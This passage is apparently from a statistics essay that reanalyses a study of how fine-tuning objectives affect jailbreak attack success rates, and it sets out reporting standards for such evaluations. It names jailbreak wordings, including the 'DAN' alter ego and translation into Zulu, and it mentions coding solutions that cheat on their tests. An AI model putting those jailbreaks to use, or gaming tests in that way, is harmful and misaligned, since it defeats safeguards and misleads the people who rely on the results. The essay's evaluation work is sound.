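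*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a general framework for such pooling. It uses Bayesian mixed models, in which related quantities share a common distribution, so estimates based on little data also draw on the rest. One of its examples has the same structure as the comparison of objectives. It uses 11,650 results from four models on 165 tasks to estimate how success changed with reasoning effort, with a separate slope for each model at each level of difficulty. Most tasks either always succeeded or always failed, and a beta-binomial model, which allows for this extra variation, predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial model. Harmful prompts may behave similarly, since a model refuses many of them every time.

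Luettgau and colleagues repeat the error that Gelman and Stern described. They conclude that more reasoning helped OpenAI's o1 on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones, because only the interval for hard tasks included zero. To show that the benefit depended on difficulty, they would need an interval for the difference between the slopes. With a Bayesian model, researchers can easily compute this interval by subtracting one slope from the other in each simulated draw from the fitted distribution.

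*HiBayES* also recommends treating two results as equivalent when one interval lies entirely inside the other. Under this rule, results can count as equivalent just because one of them is noisy. Intervals of 8% to 10% and 6% to 18% would pass, although the true rates could be 8% and 18%. An equivalence test with a stated margin is a safer way to support the claim that objectives are similar at small budgets.

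*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. It tests its methods, including mixed models, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. For accuracy on all similar questions, mixed models gave similar estimates to simple averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, which researchers can partly check. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST's summary, *New Report*, language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks but answered individual questions much more consistently in one set than in the other. The 22 models were finished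 products, so the data contain no information about how results vary between training runs.

### One training run per cell

A mixed model can't estimate how much slopes vary between training runs if each objective has only one run, even with checkpoints at six budgets. If the SFT line is steeper than the DPO line, the objective may be responsible, or the SFT run may have been unusually steep by chance. The model can't separate the objective's effect (b) from the run's own deviation (z) because the two always appear together. Software may report an error or set the variation between runs to zero, in which case the interval describes only the two trained models.

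A Bayesian model will still return an answer, but its estimate of how much runs vary comes from the prior, the assumption that researchers supply before seeing the data. Several examples in *HiBayES* use a prior under which a standard deviation is almost certainly below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. For training runs at an ASR of 7%, that prior would imply a standard deviation between runs of less than about 1.3 percentage points, and researchers could not correct it with only one run per objective.

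It is better to have a separate run for every combination of objective and budget, because the scatter of the six points around a straight line then gives some information about variation between runs. But a bend in the true curve also produces scatter, and with only one run per combination an evaluator can't tell a bend from an unlucky run. Fitting a separate value for each objective at every budget removes the assumption of a straight line, but leaves no scatter for estimating variation between runs.

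Researchers who have only single runs can show how much their conclusion depends on the unknown variation between runs. In the example with four rates, suppose each rate comes from its own run and its standard error of 1.2 points covers only variation from prompts and responses. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, the standard error of the change rises from 2.4 to 3.1 points. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the standard error rises to 4.7.

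Concentrating runs at the smallest and largest budgets can make the slope comparison more precise with only about 5% more training tokens. Training one model at each of six budgets from 25k to 800k takes 1,575k tokens per objective, while training two models at 25k and two at 800k takes 1,650k. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the difference in slope between two objectives has a standard error of 0.68 points per doubling with the first design and 0.57 with the second, ignoring error from prompts. The second design also measures variation between runs directly, but it gives no information about the shape of the curve between 25k and 800k.

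## Reanalysing a published comparison of six objectives

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer et al., January 2026) concludes that the choice of training objective matters little for safety at small data budgets but becomes a main cause of differences at large ones. The paper reports average attack success rates (ASRs) with 95% intervals, so readers can check how much of this conclusion the averages support.

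### The experiment

Most of the results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with replications on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Vennemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned on four harmless datasets: GSM8K maths problems, engineering questions from the SuperGPQA test, legal reasoning, and cybersecurity advice. They used six data budgets, up to 800,000 tokens, and kept the learning rate and batch size the same for every objective.

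The study put each harmful request into five jailbreak wordings. One primes the model to cooperate, one gives it an unrestricted alter ego called DAN, and the others use role-play, translation into Zulu and the format of an encyclopaedia article. A judge from the StrongREJECT benchmark scored the responses. The study also measured performance on the training task and "persona drift", the extent to which a model's answers to a personality test became more narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

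Vennemeyer and colleagues draw these conclusions:

- At small budgets, the objectives differ in task performance but hardly at all in ASR.
- At large budgets, SFT and DPO make models more vulnerable, while ORPO and KL regularisation largely prevent this.
- Persona drift appears mainly at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. It is strongest with SFT, similar with inoculation prompting, and absent with ORPO and KL regularisation.
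- Inoculation prompting is a practical default, because it keeps the task performance of SFT and lowers vulnerability.

### The published averages

The main table gives each objective's mean ASR on each dataset, averaged over budgets and wordings. On GSM8K, ORPO has the lowest mean, 6.8% ± 1.0 points, followed by SFT at 8.5% ± 1.2 points among the objectives discussed here. Inoculation prompting has a higher mean than SFT, and KL regularisation has the highest, 11.5%. The 4.7-point gap between the lowest and highest means is the largest on any of the four datasets.

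The intervals for ORPO (5.8% to 7.8%) and SFT (7.3% to 9.7%) overlap, but the gap is statistically significant if the two rates are independent. The intervals and p-values below are recalculations from the published rates, not results from the study. The calculations for KL regularisation use ±1.9 points, the widest margin in the table, so the last two rows are conservative.

| Pair on GSM8K | Gap | 95% interval for the gap | p-value |
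|---|---|---|---|
| SFT minus ORPO | 1.7 points | 0.1 to 3.3 | 0.03 |
| KL minus SFT | 3.0 points | 0.8 to 5.2 | 0.009 |
| KL minus ORPO | 4.7 points | 2.6 to 6.8 | 0.00002 |

The first p-value could be anywhere from 0.018 to 0.055, because the published rates and margins are rounded to one decimal place.

Seven of the 15 pairs on GSM8K have p-values below 0.05, again treating the rates as independent. About four of them survive Holm's correction, and SFT against ORPO is not among them. The seven results also overlap, because ORPO and KL regularisation are at opposite ends of the ranking and nine of the 15 pairs include at least one of them. On the other three datasets, no pair has a p-value below 0.05 even without a correction. The GSM8K gap between KL regularisation and ORPO survives a correction for all 60 comparisons across the four datasets.

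GSM8K is therefore the only dataset on which the average ASR clearly depends on the objective. All of these p-values depend on the published margins being right for comparing objectives. In the January version, Vennemeyer and colleagues do not report how they computed the ASR intervals or how many training runs they averaged for each mean.

### How much data the intervals imply

The width of an interval gives a clue to how it was calculated. If the scores were independent yes-or-no results, the number of them would be

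n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / margin)²

The published intervals imply between about 1,150 and 2,450 independent trials. For SFT, the number is 0.085 × 0.915 × (1.96 / 0.012)² ≈ 2,070, and for ORPO it is about 2,430.

These numbers are only equivalents, because the judge does not give yes-or-no verdicts. StrongREJECT's documentation describes the output of *strong_reject.evaluate* as a score between 0 and 1. Graded scores vary no more than yes-or-no scores with the same mean, so no more of them are needed to reach a given margin. Under the ordinary formula, the implied numbers are therefore upper limits on the number of independent responses.

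The number of responses to score depends on the size of the prompt list. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a full list of 313 harmful requests and a subset of 60 used for human ratings. Five wordings at six budgets give 30 responses per request, so for each objective the full list would produce 9,390 responses and a list of 60 would produce 1,800.

If 1,800 responses were treated as independent, the margin would be at most ±1.3 points for SFT and ±1.2 for ORPO. The published margins of ±1.2 and ±1.0 fit these limits well. The introductory example in the StrongREJECT documentation is also weak evidence for 1,800, because it combines a short version of the prompt list with the same cooperative wording that Vennemeyer and colleagues used. But the widest intervals in the table are too wide for 1,800 independent responses and imply only about 1,150.

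If the 9,390 responses were treated as independent, the margin for SFT would be at most ±0.6 points, half the published figure. The published margins would be consistent with the full list if the calculation had accounted for similarity between responses to the same request. For yes-or-no scores, a correlation of 0.12 between such responses would reproduce the SFT margin, and 0.10 would reproduce the ORPO margin.

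The widths alone are not enough to confirm either explanation. The difference matters because only the first would make the published intervals too narrow.

### Clustering and pairing

Suppose first that the calculation treated all responses as independent. With 30 responses per request and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The standard errors should then be √3.9 ≈ 2.0 times as large. The gap between SFT and ORPO becomes 1.7 ± 3.1 points, with a p-value of 0.28. Even a correlation of 0.007 would raise the p-value above 0.05.

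*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, so a doubling would not be unusual.

Pairing works in the opposite direction, assuming that every objective faced the same requests. The relevant correlation here is between the two objectives' average scores on each request. If the same requests were risky to the same degree under both objectives, that correlation would be about 0.77. (It would not reach 1, because an average of 30 responses still contains some noise.)

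| Were the responses treated as independent? | Recalculation | Gap between SFT and ORPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 1.7 ± 1.6 points | 0.03 |
| Yes | Add clustering | 1.7 ± 3.1 points | 0.28 |
| Yes | Add clustering, then pair with a correlation of 0.5 | 1.7 ± 2.2 points | 0.13 |
| Yes | Add clustering, then pair with a correlation of 0.77 | 1.7 ± 1.5 points | 0.03 |
| No, clustering was already included | Pair with a correlation of 0.5 | 1.7 ± 1.1 points | 0.003 |
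| No, clustering was already included | Pair with a correlation of 0.77 | 1.7 ± 0.8 points | Below 0.001 |

In the best case, pairing cancels the effect of clustering almost exactly, and the p-value returns to about its original value. The same published rates are therefore compatible with weak, moderate or strong evidence about the trained models. Anyone with the individual scores could find out how strong the evidence is by averaging each request's 30 scores under each objective, subtracting, and computing an interval from the differences.

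The gap between KL regularisation and ORPO is less sensitive. With clustering and no pairing, it is 4.7 ± 4.2 points. This interval still excludes zero, but the gap would no longer be significant after correcting for 15 comparisons.

### The missing training runs

Reanalysing the scores can't show how much the ASR would change if Vennemeyer and colleagues retrained the models. They say they computed the intervals for the legal reasoning and cybersecurity task scores over the evaluation set, which leaves out variation between training runs. If they computed the ASR intervals the same way, those intervals apply only to the particular models they trained and not to the objectives in general.

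The size of this omission depends on the design. The study defines a budget as the total number of tokens consumed in training, which suggests a separate run for each budget but does not rule out checkpoints from one long run. Six separate runs would average out some of the variation, while six checkpoints might share most of it. Starting from the published margins, and assuming in the last column that the checkpoints share all of it, the gap between SFT and ORPO would be:

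| Standard deviation between runs | Separate run at each budget | One run with six checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 ± 1.6 points | 1.7 ± 1.6 points |
| 1 point | 1.7 ± 1.9 points | 1.7 ± 3.2 points |
| 2 points | 1.7 ± 2.7 points | 1.7 ± 5.8 points |

A standard deviation of only 0.6 points would remove significance even with separate runs. The earlier evidence suggested a standard deviation of about 2 points, though it came from different kinds of training and at higher rates. At 2 points, even the narrowest interval in the previous table, ±0.8, would widen to ±2.4 with separate runs.

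If the standard deviation is 2 points, the gap between KL regularisation and ORPO is 4.7 ± 3.1 points with separate runs and 4.7 ± 5.9 points with checkpoints from one run. With separate runs, clustering and no pairing, the margin is ± 4.8 points. The interval for this gap, the largest in the table, therefore excludes zero under most of these adjustments applied one at a time, but not under the most pessimistic ones. The interval for the gap between SFT and ORPO excludes zero under very few of them.

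### What the judge adds to a low rate

Vennemeyer and colleagues used the smaller of StrongREJECT's two judges, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to reproduce the ratings of a larger one.

To check both judges, Souly and colleagues had people rate 1,361 responses. On the scale from 0 to 1, the smaller judge scored responses 0.023 lower on average than people did, and it ranked jailbreaks in nearly the same order. But responses that people considered completely harmless received an average score of 0.035.

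That figure matters when the ASR is low. If about 93% of a model's responses are harmless and the judge scores them as it did in that check, they add about 3.3 points to the measured rate, almost half of ORPO's 6.8%. A small difference in how the judge scores harmless responses from different models could then look like a difference in safety. For example, if harmless responses scored 0.030 on average for one objective and 0.048 for another, that would produce the whole 1.7-point gap between ORPO and SFT.

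Hossain and colleagues scored their tampered models with both StrongREJECT judges and found largely the same patterns, which is somewhat reassuring. But the differences they compared were much larger. On the smaller judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, and the version defended by TAR averaged 0.41. The two judges may also make the same mistakes, since one was trained on the other's ratings.

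The score can also fall because a model has become worse at answering. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to reduce the quality of the answers. Fine-tuning on short maths solutions could have a similar effect, and its size could depend on the objective. Reporting the refusal rate next to the ASR would help distinguish safer models from less capable ones.

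### Where the table and the text disagree

According to the text, KL regularisation substantially reduces vulnerability at large budgets, yet its average ASR on GSM8K is the highest of the six objectives. Inoculation prompting, according to the text, reduces vulnerability "across domains and training scales", but its average ASR on GSM8K is higher than that of SFT.

Averaging over budgets is the most obvious explanation for KL regularisation, but it is hard to reconcile with the numbers. An objective can have a high average and still be the safer choice at 800,000 tokens if its rates are high early on and then stay flat. However, a 3.0-point difference in the mean of six budgets is a total of 18 points. If KL regularisation were 2 points safer than SFT at each of the two largest budgets, it would have to be 5.5 points worse on average at the other four. According to the text, the objectives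 were similar at small budgets. If they were tied at the two smallest, KL regularisation would have to be 11 points worse than SFT on average at the two middle budgets.

Averaging over wordings could also contribute. The main text shows results for the DAN wording, and the others are in an appendix. If KL regularisation were 2 points safer than SFT under DAN, it would need to be about 4.3 points worse on average under the other four wordings to produce the published difference. This is possible, but it would mean that the DAN result is not typical.

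The same averaging can hide a benefit. If an objective lowered the ASR under one effective wording by 10 points and left the other four unchanged, its mean ASR would fall by only 2 points.

Averaging can't explain the conflict for inoculation prompting. If its rate were below that of SFT at every budget, its average would be lower too. Its rate must have been higher than that of SFT for at least one budget or wording on GSM8K, unless the table and the text come from different results.

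Other explanations are possible:

- One or two unlucky training runs could have raised the GSM8K average for either objective.
- The abstract discusses vulnerability and persona drift together. The evidence for KL regularisation is much clearer for persona drift, where the study found virtually none at any budget.
- The penalty in KL regularisation had a weight of only 0.001. A penalty that weak might make the method behave much like SFT, but this would not explain a higher ASR, and it fits poorly with the difference in persona drift.
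- The table could contain an error, such as two rows in the wrong order.

Inoculation prompting may have been a poor match for this data. The post *Inoculation prompting* illustrates the method with coding solutions that cheat on their tests, but the GSM8K solutions contain no such behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues added an inoculation instruction to about half the training prompts. The model may therefore have learned to answer normally when a prompt also asks for bad behaviour, which could make it slightly more willing to answer jailbreak prompts. This explanation is speculative, but researchers could test it by replacing the inoculation instruction with a neutral one of the same length.

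### The objective and the data changed together

Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the comparison as holding the data fixed. The task examples were fixed, but the data for DPO and ORPO also included unsafe responses to reject, which the SFT data lacked.

ORPO's low ASR may therefore come from its loss, the unsafe examples or the combination of the two. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the contrast between safe and unsafe responses may explain ORPO's robustness. The direction of that contrast matters. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that ORPO damaged safety more than five other methods did when the preferred responses were the harmful ones.

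The DPO result is evidence that the extra data is not enough on its own. DPO also received unsafe responses to reject, yet Vennemeyer and colleagues report that vulnerability under DPO grew with the budget much as it did under SFT. They hypothesise that ORPO does better because it keeps a supervised term, which ties the model to the preferred responses, whereas DPO only compares responses with each other.

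Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. Researchers could train with ORPO using rejected responses that are wrong but harmless, which would remove the safety information but keep the preference loss. They could also add refusals of unsafe requests to the SFT data, which would supply safety information without that loss. If ORPO's advantage disappeared in either experiment, developers using SFT might get most of the benefit by changing their data.

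Under the shared settings, ORPO performed worse than SFT on the training task at small budgets, so part of its low average ASR could reflect slower learning. The study plots ASR against task performance, which is the right way to check for this. A stronger analysis would compare the ASRs of models matched on task performance, although each objective might need a different budget to reach the same performance.

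### The claims the evidence can support

The best-supported claim about vulnerability is that, among the models Vennemeyer and colleagues trained on GSM8K, ORPO led to a lower average ASR than KL regularisation. The evidence that ORPO is safer than SFT is weaker but worth taking seriously. When Vennemeyer and colleagues repeated the GSM8K comparison with the Gemma model, ORPO again had the lowest ASR at larger budgets, while ASR rose more steeply for SFT and DPO. If the six objectives were equally safe, the same one would have the lowest ASR again by chance about one time in six. Because the replication required new training runs, it provides evidence about run-to-run variation that more prompts could not. It doesn't show how much the results depend on the choice of unsafe examples, because ORPO presumably received the same ones in both cases.

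For the other three datasets, the averages show no detectable difference between objectives, but this does not establish that the objectives are equally safe. If two rates differ by 0.5 points and each has a margin of error of ±1.9, the 90% interval for the gap runs from −1.8 to 2.8 points, so an equivalence test with a 2-point margin would fail.

The main conclusion, that the objectives diverge as the budget grows, needs the results at each budget, because an average over budgets cannot show change. The study plots these results with 95% intervals for Llama. Each point uses only a sixth of the responses included in an average. If the responses were independent and the rates were near their averages, the margin would be about ±3.8 points for the gap between SFT and ORPO at one budget, and about ±5.4 for the change in that gap between two budgets. Pairing would narrow both margins, and variation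 between runs would widen them. A large divergence could still be visible, but one of 2 or 3 points could not be distinguished from chance. The interaction test from the previous section would show whether the curves separate.

Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They tested mid-sized models, trained only a small set of added weights in each, and used only single prompts as attacks. They also call their explanations for the differences hypotheses.

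Of the recommendations, using inoculation prompting by default fits the averages least well. It may still be a sensible choice because it needs few resources and gives good task performance. But the average ASR gives a developer training on data like GSM8K no evidence that it is safer than SFT, so they would have to test both on their own model.

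## Writing up the results so that others can check them

Vennemeyer and colleagues could have settled most doubts about their averages by adding a few sentences on their methods and publishing a file of scores.

Such omissions are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that they typically gave a rate without an interval, although 94% acknowledged uncertainty in some form, usually in a disclaimer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot. Nine discussed limitations or remaining risks in some depth, but none cited an independent check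 of its main claim. None of these reviews covers fine-tuning attack studies separately, so the rates for those studies may differ.

### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires a completed checklist with every paper and rejects papers that leave it out. Item 7 concerns error bars. Authors should:

- state which sources of variation the bars capture, such as the random starting weights or the split between training and test data;
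- explain the method, such as a formula or a bootstrap;
- give the assumptions, such as normally distributed errors;
- make clear whether each bar is a standard deviation or a standard error of the mean;
- avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

The last point often matters for low attack success rates (ASRs). For one success in 60 prompts, the normal interval runs from −1.6% to 4.9%.

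A "yes" to item 7 can mean very different things. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) answers "yes" and describes error bars clustered by test item, which show how precisely the study measured an average. *HelpBench* (2026) answers "yes" and describes standard deviations of the responses to each question, which show how much the responses varied. Authors can also answer "no" with a good reason, and NeurIPS gives the amount of computing required as an example.

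Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, calls the expansion of these questions since 2023 "statistics creep", though he agrees that checking whether a result is stable is worthwhile. A longer form doesn't guarantee a better analysis, but readers need the answers to interpret a gap of a few points between two objectives.

### What to report, and why

Item 7 has to suit every kind of machine learning paper, so it doesn't mention judges, data budgets or jailbreak wordings. Newer guidance for AI evaluations fills only some of these gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires an interval or standard error as a minimum, and also the number of evaluation runs for full credit. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking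 automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, but it excludes red-team tests and the interpretation of results, the two subjects that matter most here.

For a fine-tuning attack study, the report should include:

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The target quantity: which models, which requests and what kind of attacker | The same scores give one interval for the trained models and a wider one for the objective |
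| The numbers of requests, wordings, responses per request, training runs and checkpoints | A total of 12,000 responses could come from 40 training runs or from two |
| What the interval varies over | An interval over requests gives no information about other seeds |
| The formula, or the unit that a bootstrap resamples | Resampling single responses instead of whole requests can make an interval half as wide as it should be |
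| The weight of each budget in any average, with the rate at each budget | Other weights can reverse the ranking |
| The comparisons and equivalence margin chosen in advance, and the number of comparisons made | Otherwise, a planned result looks the same as the most striking of 60 |
| The judge's true and false positive rates for each objective, with the number of human labels | A three-point difference in false positive rates can add almost three points to a gap |
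| The number of settings tried for each objective, and how the researchers chose among them | A longer search can produce a gap between equally safe objectives |

Most of these items take one sentence. *BioDisclose* (2026), for example, states that its intervals reflect variation across the scenarios tested, not across repeated responses or all possible misuse requests. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) reports resampling whole cases 20,000 times and using the same resampled cases for both models in each comparison.

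Choices made in advance need a dated record, such as a public preregistration. *MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes setting pass marks before seeing any scores, so that nobody can choose a mark to fit the result. The researchers did not do this themselves, and they report that their system would have failed two criteria under a uniform pass mark of 0.80.

### A model table and figure

Suppose researchers compare SFT and DPO at four budgets. They use five seeds and train a separate model for every combination, which takes 40 training runs. Each model answers the same 300 harmful requests once. Before training, the researchers plan two comparisons: the gap at 400,000 tokens, and how much the gap grows between 50,000 and 400,000. The results table might look like this:

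| Tokens | ASR with SFT | ASR with DPO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50k | 7.0% (5.0 to 9.0) | 6.0% (4.5 to 7.5) | 1.0 (−0.5 to 2.5) |
| 100k | 8.4% (6.1 to 10.7) | 6.6% (5.2 to 8.0) | 1.8 (0.4 to 3.2) |
| 200k | 10.0% (8.0 to 12.0) | 7.4% (6.0 to 8.8) | 2.6 (0.5 to 4.7) |
| 400k | 12.0% (9.2 to 14.8) | 8.0% (6.0 to 10.0) | 4.0 (1.7 to 6.3) |
| Mean, equal weights | 9.4% (7.2 to 11.5) | 7.0% (5.7 to 8.3) | 2.4 (0.7 to 4.0) |
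| Change from 50k to 400k | 5.0 points (3.8 to 6.2) | 2.0 points (0.0 to 4.0) | 3.0 (1.2 to 4.8) |

The caption could read, "Values are means over five training runs, with 95% t intervals. Gaps are SFT minus DPO, paired by seed. The intervals cover variation between training runs and between sampled responses, but not judge errors or the choice of requests."

Both planned comparisons have p-values of about 0.009 and remain significant after Holm's correction. The caption or text should add that the t intervals assume roughly normal differences between runs, since a sign-flip test, which doesn't assume normality, can't reach significance with five seeds.

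The figure needs two panels, one above the other, with the same logarithmic axis for tokens. The upper panel shows each run's ASR as a small point, coloured by objective, with a line through each objective's means. If the budgets are checkpoints of the same runs, a thin line should also join each run's points. The lower panel shows the paired gap at each budget with its 95% interval, a line at zero and a shaded band for the equivalence margin.

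The lower panel shows that at 400,000 tokens the interval for the gap between SFT and DPO excludes zero, even though their separate intervals overlap. Without this panel, readers could make the common mistake of taking the overlap to mean that there is no difference.

The points for individual runs show whether one unusual model is responsible for a result. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, plotted averages over seeds during pretraining, with 95% intervals. Most intervals were almost too narrow to see, but one model had a wide interval near the end. Plots of the separate seeds showed that a single outlying checkpoint caused it. Points also have the same meaning however many runs there are, unlike a min–max band.

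### Three claims rewritten

The first two claims below refer to the model table. The third refers to a separate test in which one fine-tuned model refused all 300 requests.

| Overclaim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "DPO is safer than SFT." | "After fine-tuning on 400,000 tokens, SFT models fulfilled 12.0% of our 300 requests on average and DPO models 8.0%, a gap of 4.0 points (95% interval 1.7 to 6.3, five seeds)." |
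| "At small budgets, the objectives are equally safe." | "At 50,000 tokens, the gap was 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). We could not show that it was within our margin of 2 points." |
| "The model's safeguards survive fine-tuning." | "One fine-tuned model fulfilled none of 300 requests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%. We did not test other seeds or stronger attacks." |

The first overclaim leaves out the data budget and the requests. A full version of the claim would also name the base model and the training data. The second is an overclaim because a non-significant gap is not evidence of equality.

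For results like the third, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) provides a short template. The template covers the type of harm, how testers tried to elicit it, the numbers of trials and successes, the effective sample size after clustering and an exact upper limit. If trials are strongly clustered, researchers should also report an interval from a model that accounts for the clustering.

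Rankings need similar care. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 medical cases, and each system passed between five and eight. Even the best and worst systems did not differ significantly (p = 0.55), so the paper concluded that its results supported the range of scores but not the order of the systems.

### Releasing the score of every response

Readers may have questions that they can't answer from summary tables. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example from jailbreak research, where papers often report attack success rates for several variants of an attack but rarely show which prompts each variant succeeded on, so readers can't work out how many prompts at least one variant succeeded on.

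A file with one row per response solves this. Each row should identify the objective, budget, training run, request, wording and response number, and give the judge's score and any human label. For the model table, the file would have 12,000 rows. It would allow other researchers to:

- compute clustered standard errors and paired differences;
- resample requests as well as runs, which would extend the claim to similar requests;
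- apply other budget weights or another threshold for success;
- fit a mixed model to test whether the objectives diverge;
- correct the rates for judge errors, if the file includes enough human labels.

The data can also show how much independent information the responses contain. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) ran ten trials for every combination of nine scenarios and nine models. Most combinations gave the same result in all ten trials, so the extra trials added little information. The released results include the correlation within combinations and the design effect.

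A standard format makes such files easier to combine. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) builds on Every Eval Ever, a shared format that can hold results for single test items. It also reports that, in a collection of published results covering 5,816 models, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result.

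None of the listed columns has to contain harmful text. Researchers can identify requests from a public benchmark by its version and item numbers, and private requests by random identifiers. They should check free-text columns before release, because a judge's written explanation may quote the response.

Outsiders need the responses to check whether the judge was right. Researchers can publish the scores openly and share the text only with approved researchers who agree to conditions on its use. Harmful training data and the fine-tuned models need the same protection, though researchers can publish the order of the training examples as a list of identifiers. NeurIPS accepts that some authors cannot release their data, and asks for safeguards such as access restrictions when data or models carry a high risk of misuse. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure to balance openness against the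 danger of spreading hazardous information.

### When a team can afford only one run per cell

A study with one training run for each objective and budget can still be useful if it makes claims about the trained models and not about the objectives. At a minimum, the team should:

- give the number of runs next to the main result, and not only in an appendix;
- compare models on the same requests and report an interval for each gap;
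- check the judge against human labels for the models in the main comparison;
- show how the main result would change if training runs varied by plausible amounts;
- release the score of every response.

The earlier paired example, with one SFT model and one DPO model tested on the same 500 requests, shows how this works. For a claim about the objectives, the interval depends on an assumption the team can't check:

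| Assumed standard deviation between runs | 95% interval for the gap between objectives |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.2 to 7.8 points |
| 2 points | −2.1 to 10.1 points |

If the interval also covers variation between training runs, it includes zero when the standard deviation between runs is above about 1.1 points. The team could write: "The model we trained with DPO fulfilled 8% of 500 requests, and the one we trained with SFT fulfilled 12% (gap 4.0 points, 95% interval 1.4 to 6.6). We trained one model with each objective, so this interval does not cover variation between training runs. If runs vary with a standard deviation of more than about 1.1 points, the data are compatible with no difference between the objectives."

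*Design and Evaluation of Epira* (2026), a study of an automated interviewer for contact tracing, has a shorter statement of the same kind. The researchers explain that their intervals reflect variation between cases because they ran each simulated case once per condition.

If the team can do a few more runs, it should repeat those for the two objectives in its main comparison at the largest data budget. Three runs of each objective would give a rough estimate of the variation between runs, which could replace the assumed values. Dropping one or two of the other objectives may free enough computing time.
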